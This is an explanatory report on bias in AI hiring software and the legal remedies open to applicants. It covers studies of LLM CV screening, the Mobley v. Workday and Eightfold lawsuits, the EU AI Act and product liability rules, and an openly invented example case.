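*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes a different kind of unfairness, in which models favour CVs they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs.

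Neither study tests career gaps or disabilities. An older one, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko and colleagues, 2024), looked at disability. The researchers took one student's CV and made six versions that added a disability-related award, scholarship and other activities. GPT-4 compared each version with the original ten times. Although nothing was removed from the original, GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first in only about a quarter of the 60 comparisons. Written instructions to avoid prejudice against disabled people raised that to 37 of 60. The study used one CV, one job and a model that is now old, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is today.

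### Whether the vendor counts as an employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, lost his IT job around 2017. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he then applied more than 100 times, without success, to companies that use Workday's hiring software. One rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023.

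The main claim in *Mobley v. Workday* is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday replied that laws about employers don't apply to it because it sells software and doesn't hire its clients' staff. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the case continue. She held that Workday wasn't an employment agency but might count as an employer because, on Mobley's account, it acted as its clients' agent. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, she reasoned that the software performed a function that employees had traditionally performed.

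At that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true and asks whether the law offers a remedy. The ruling therefore established that a vendor can be liable, but it did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which people have to join individually, and more than 15,000 did. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that the company cited rulings by two federal appeals courts. The claim was still in the case in November.

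Lin ruled on further claims in June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she let the claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, she also let a claim continue that the software filters people out by "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history, a practice that could harm applicants who have been ill.

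### The argument about one answer for everyone

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday's tools rely on historical hiring data and apply the same screening logic for every customer. If so, a court could decide for everyone at once whether the tools disadvantage protected groups.

Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings. The case concerns three features: one compares a CV with a posting, another rates how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third searches past applicants for people to suggest. Workday says that two companies built them on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure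 them, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

The point about different features and settings is serious because Karvonen and Marks showed that a model can be fair with one prompt and unfair with another. A finding about one employer's settings may therefore not hold for another employer. But the plaintiffs could reply that if a feature is biased before anyone configures it, most customers will inherit the bias.

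Workday's argument from outcomes is weaker. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. But most job applications fail anyway. If biased software cut an applicant's chance of an interview from 2% to 1%, the failure rate would rise from 98% to 99%, and nobody could detect that in a few hundred applications. Mobley's 1:30 a.m. email is also weak evidence about the scoring features, since an employer can set up automatic rejections for applicants who give the wrong answer to a yes/no question.

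The best evidence would be a comparison of scores across thousands of applicants of different ages. The plaintiffs' expert hasn't made one, because the data Workday and its customers handed over contain no ages. Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that it tests its products for bias. Leaving age out doesn't prevent age bias, because a graduation date or a long career can reveal an applicant's age. The omission also makes any bias harder to measure.

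Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she grants Workday's request, the people who joined the age claim could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few are likely to, because a claim about one job is worth little but needs the same expensive evidence about the software as the group claim.

### Hiring scores as consumer reports

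In the second suit, filed in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik claim that Eightfold AI's scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that governs credit bureaus. If they are, Eightfold and its customers should have told applicants about the reports, got their permission and let them dispute errors. This claim doesn't depend on whether the scores are biased.

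Eightfold rates applicants from 0 to 5. Its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that the software also describes traits such as teamwork or introversion and predicts people's future jobs. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold collects data from social media and other sources, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates or employers provide.

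That disagreement about facts may decide the case. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The argument is fairly strong if the program only reads the CV the applicant sent to that employer, but much weaker if it adds facts about the applicant from elsewhere, as a credit bureau does. The billion profiles don't settle which of these the program does, because a company can use other people's records to train a formula without reporting anything about them.

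National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) identifies another obstacle, which is that a software vendor arguably doesn't assemble or evaluate information "for the purpose of providing consumer reports to third parties", as the definition of a reporting agency requires. In 2024 the federal consumer regulator issued guidance that such scores probably do count as consumer reports, but it withdrew it under the Trump administration. The suit was still pending in August.

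The plaintiffs don't have to prove that any score was wrong. The Act sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. A victory would give applicants a copy of the report, which they would need to find out whether the score was unfair, but it would do less to correct the score. As with credit files, applicants could dispute errors but not an accurately reported career gap, and it isn't clear how anyone would verify or refute the label "introvert".

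An error or a harsh rule in hiring software can also count against an applicant at every company that uses it. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, compares repeated rejection by one algorithm at many companies to a blacklist, according to CNews, which summarised a Guardian report on the case. If ten recruiters read an unusual CV, one of them may like it, but ten companies using the same software with similar settings may all give it the same low score.

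US states have begun to regulate hiring software too, but their rules don't always require it to be accurate. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that California agencies investigating discrimination can consider whether anyone tested the system for bias. Colorado, by contrast, repealed a law that would have required risk management and annual impact assessments. From January 2027, its replacement will mostly require notice and disclosure.

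### Provider, deployer and applicant in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under the Act, the "provider" is usually the vendor, which this report calls the designer, and the "deployer" is the employer.

Most of the duties that affect reliability fall on the provider. Under Article 10, the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider must look for likely biases and identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance. It must also manage risks, test the system, write technical documentation, build in logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. In the instructions, the provider must tell the employer how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular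 groups.

The requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" gives applicants with unusual careers only limited protection. A vendor's data could include the right proportion of people with ten-year career gaps and still contain only 60 of them. The duty to identify gaps in the data is more useful, because a vendor that takes it seriously would have to admit that the tool has little basis for scoring such people.

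The employer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the system works. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious problems. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

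The applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86 if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the employer must give this explanation, using information from the vendor, and that the right applies even when a person took part in the decision. The right therefore covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The Act also lets people complain to a regulator, but gives them no claim for compensation.

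A company that only supplies training data has no Article 10 duty of its own. The vendor answers to the regulator for the data, and if the data are poor, it has to rely on its contract with the supplier. The Act requires written agreements with companies that supply components and services for a high-risk system, but a vendor that didn't ask where the records came from can't pass its duty on to the supplier.

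An employer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the software, modifies it substantially or uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A small firm that tells a general chatbot to rank its applicants could therefore become the provider of a hiring system, with testing and documentation duties it has no means of meeting.

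### What applies now and what has to wait

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring software because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay covers the duties of both vendors and employers.

Software already on the market may remain outside the Act for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act will apply to a high-risk system marketed before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Different rules apply to public authorities. Two job applicants could therefore have different rights in 2028 because one employer uses software marketed before that date and the other uses a newer product.

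Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86, the right to an explanation, among the parts of the Act with later dates, so the right has nominally applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply to hiring until December 2027. An applicant who demanded an explanation today would probably face that objection, as well as one based on the exemption for older software.

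The amendment makes testing for bias easier by letting employers, and not just vendors, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct it, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. This matters for disability because health data count as sensitive. The rule protecting sensitive data never prevented testing for age bias, since age isn't in that category.

### Software as a defective product

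The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI software used over the internet, is a product. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care, and the defect can come from a later update or from what the system learned in use.

If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

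These rules do little for most rejected applicants because the Directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss by itself. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data. An applicant who develops diagnosed depression might therefore have a claim, but would have to show that the score caused it. Losing a salary is not enough. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in other AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

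Data suppliers are also mostly outside the Directive, because information as such isn't a product. The Directive makes an exception for a continuous supply of data that a product needs to work, such as traffic reports for a navigation system. A company that sold a vendor one batch of old CVs would be very unlikely to fall under this exception.

### An invented case: Marta's ten-year gap

Marta, a bookkeeper in Lisbon, stopped working for ten years because of a serious illness and has since recovered. In January 2028 she applies for a job. The employer uses software that its vendor first sold two weeks earlier, so the AI Act applies in full. The software gives her 38 out of 100, mainly because of the gap, and ranks her 240th of 300. The recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, and Marta gets a rejection.

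| | Must do | Can prove | Can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data supplier | Whatever its contract requires | Where the records came from | The next batch of data |
| Vendor | Check the data for gaps and bias, test the system, document its limits | How many similar people the data contain, and Marta's score without the gap | The formula, for all its customers |
| Employer | Assign oversight, tell Marta about the software, explain the decision | Whether anyone read her application | The cut-off, and her rejection |
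| Marta | Nothing | Why she stopped work, and what she can do | Her covering letter |

A competent recruiter reviews the ranking and can override it, but she never gets as far as Marta's application, at number 240. Although the employer may believe that this review meets its oversight duty, proper oversight would include reading some low-ranked applications, chosen at random or because the data contain few people like the applicant. If nobody looks at them, Marta could also argue that the score was in effect the decision, as the EU's highest court reasoned about credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

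Marta asks for an explanation and learns that the gap lowered her score. That is true, so she has nothing to correct, but she can use the explanation as evidence. EU law on equal treatment at work forbids rules that disadvantage disabled people without good reason, and its definition of disability can include a long illness. Once Marta shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. It would need evidence that a ten-year gap predicts poor bookkeeping. That evidence could only come from the vendor, which probably couldn't provide it from 60 records and three hires.

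If Marta wins, the employer pays. Whether it can recover the money depends on its contract with the vendor. Mondaq describes a "liability squeeze" in which US courts hold vendors more accountable while vendors use their contracts to shift the risk to customers. Before buying, an employer can refuse such a contract or ask the vendor to score a few dozen CVs with and without a long gap. That test would take an afternoon and would have exposed the rule that led to Marta's rejection.

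Her discrimination claim depends on the reason for the gap. If she had spent the ten years sailing round the world, the score would be just as poorly founded, but she would have no such claim. The vendor's duties on data and testing would still apply, and she could complain to the regulator, but nobody would owe her compensation for the bad prediction.

### Judges that only rank AI models

Hardly any of this applies to an automated judge that compares AI models. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers decisions about people in areas such as hiring, credit and education, but not the ranking of chatbots. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, Article 22 of the GDPR and the discrimination law in Mobley's case all protect individuals. A developer whose model gets an unfairly low score would have to rely on any contract it had with whoever ran the test, or on general law about false statements in business.

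The rules can still cover such a judge indirectly. If a vendor uses an LLM judge to test its hiring software, the vendor must document the test and is responsible for relying on a bad test. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks, and they are responsible for that evaluation even if a judge does the grading. In both cases the duty belongs to the company that relies on the verdict, and whoever built the judge may have no duties beyond those in a contract.

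An employer can also put the same software to a new use. For example, a company might use a judge to compare answers from two chatbots, then have it score answers written by customer-service staff and use those scores to decide promotions. Evaluating workers is on the high-risk list, so the company would need evidence that the judge was accurate and fair for that purpose. A record of how well it ranked chatbots would not be enough.
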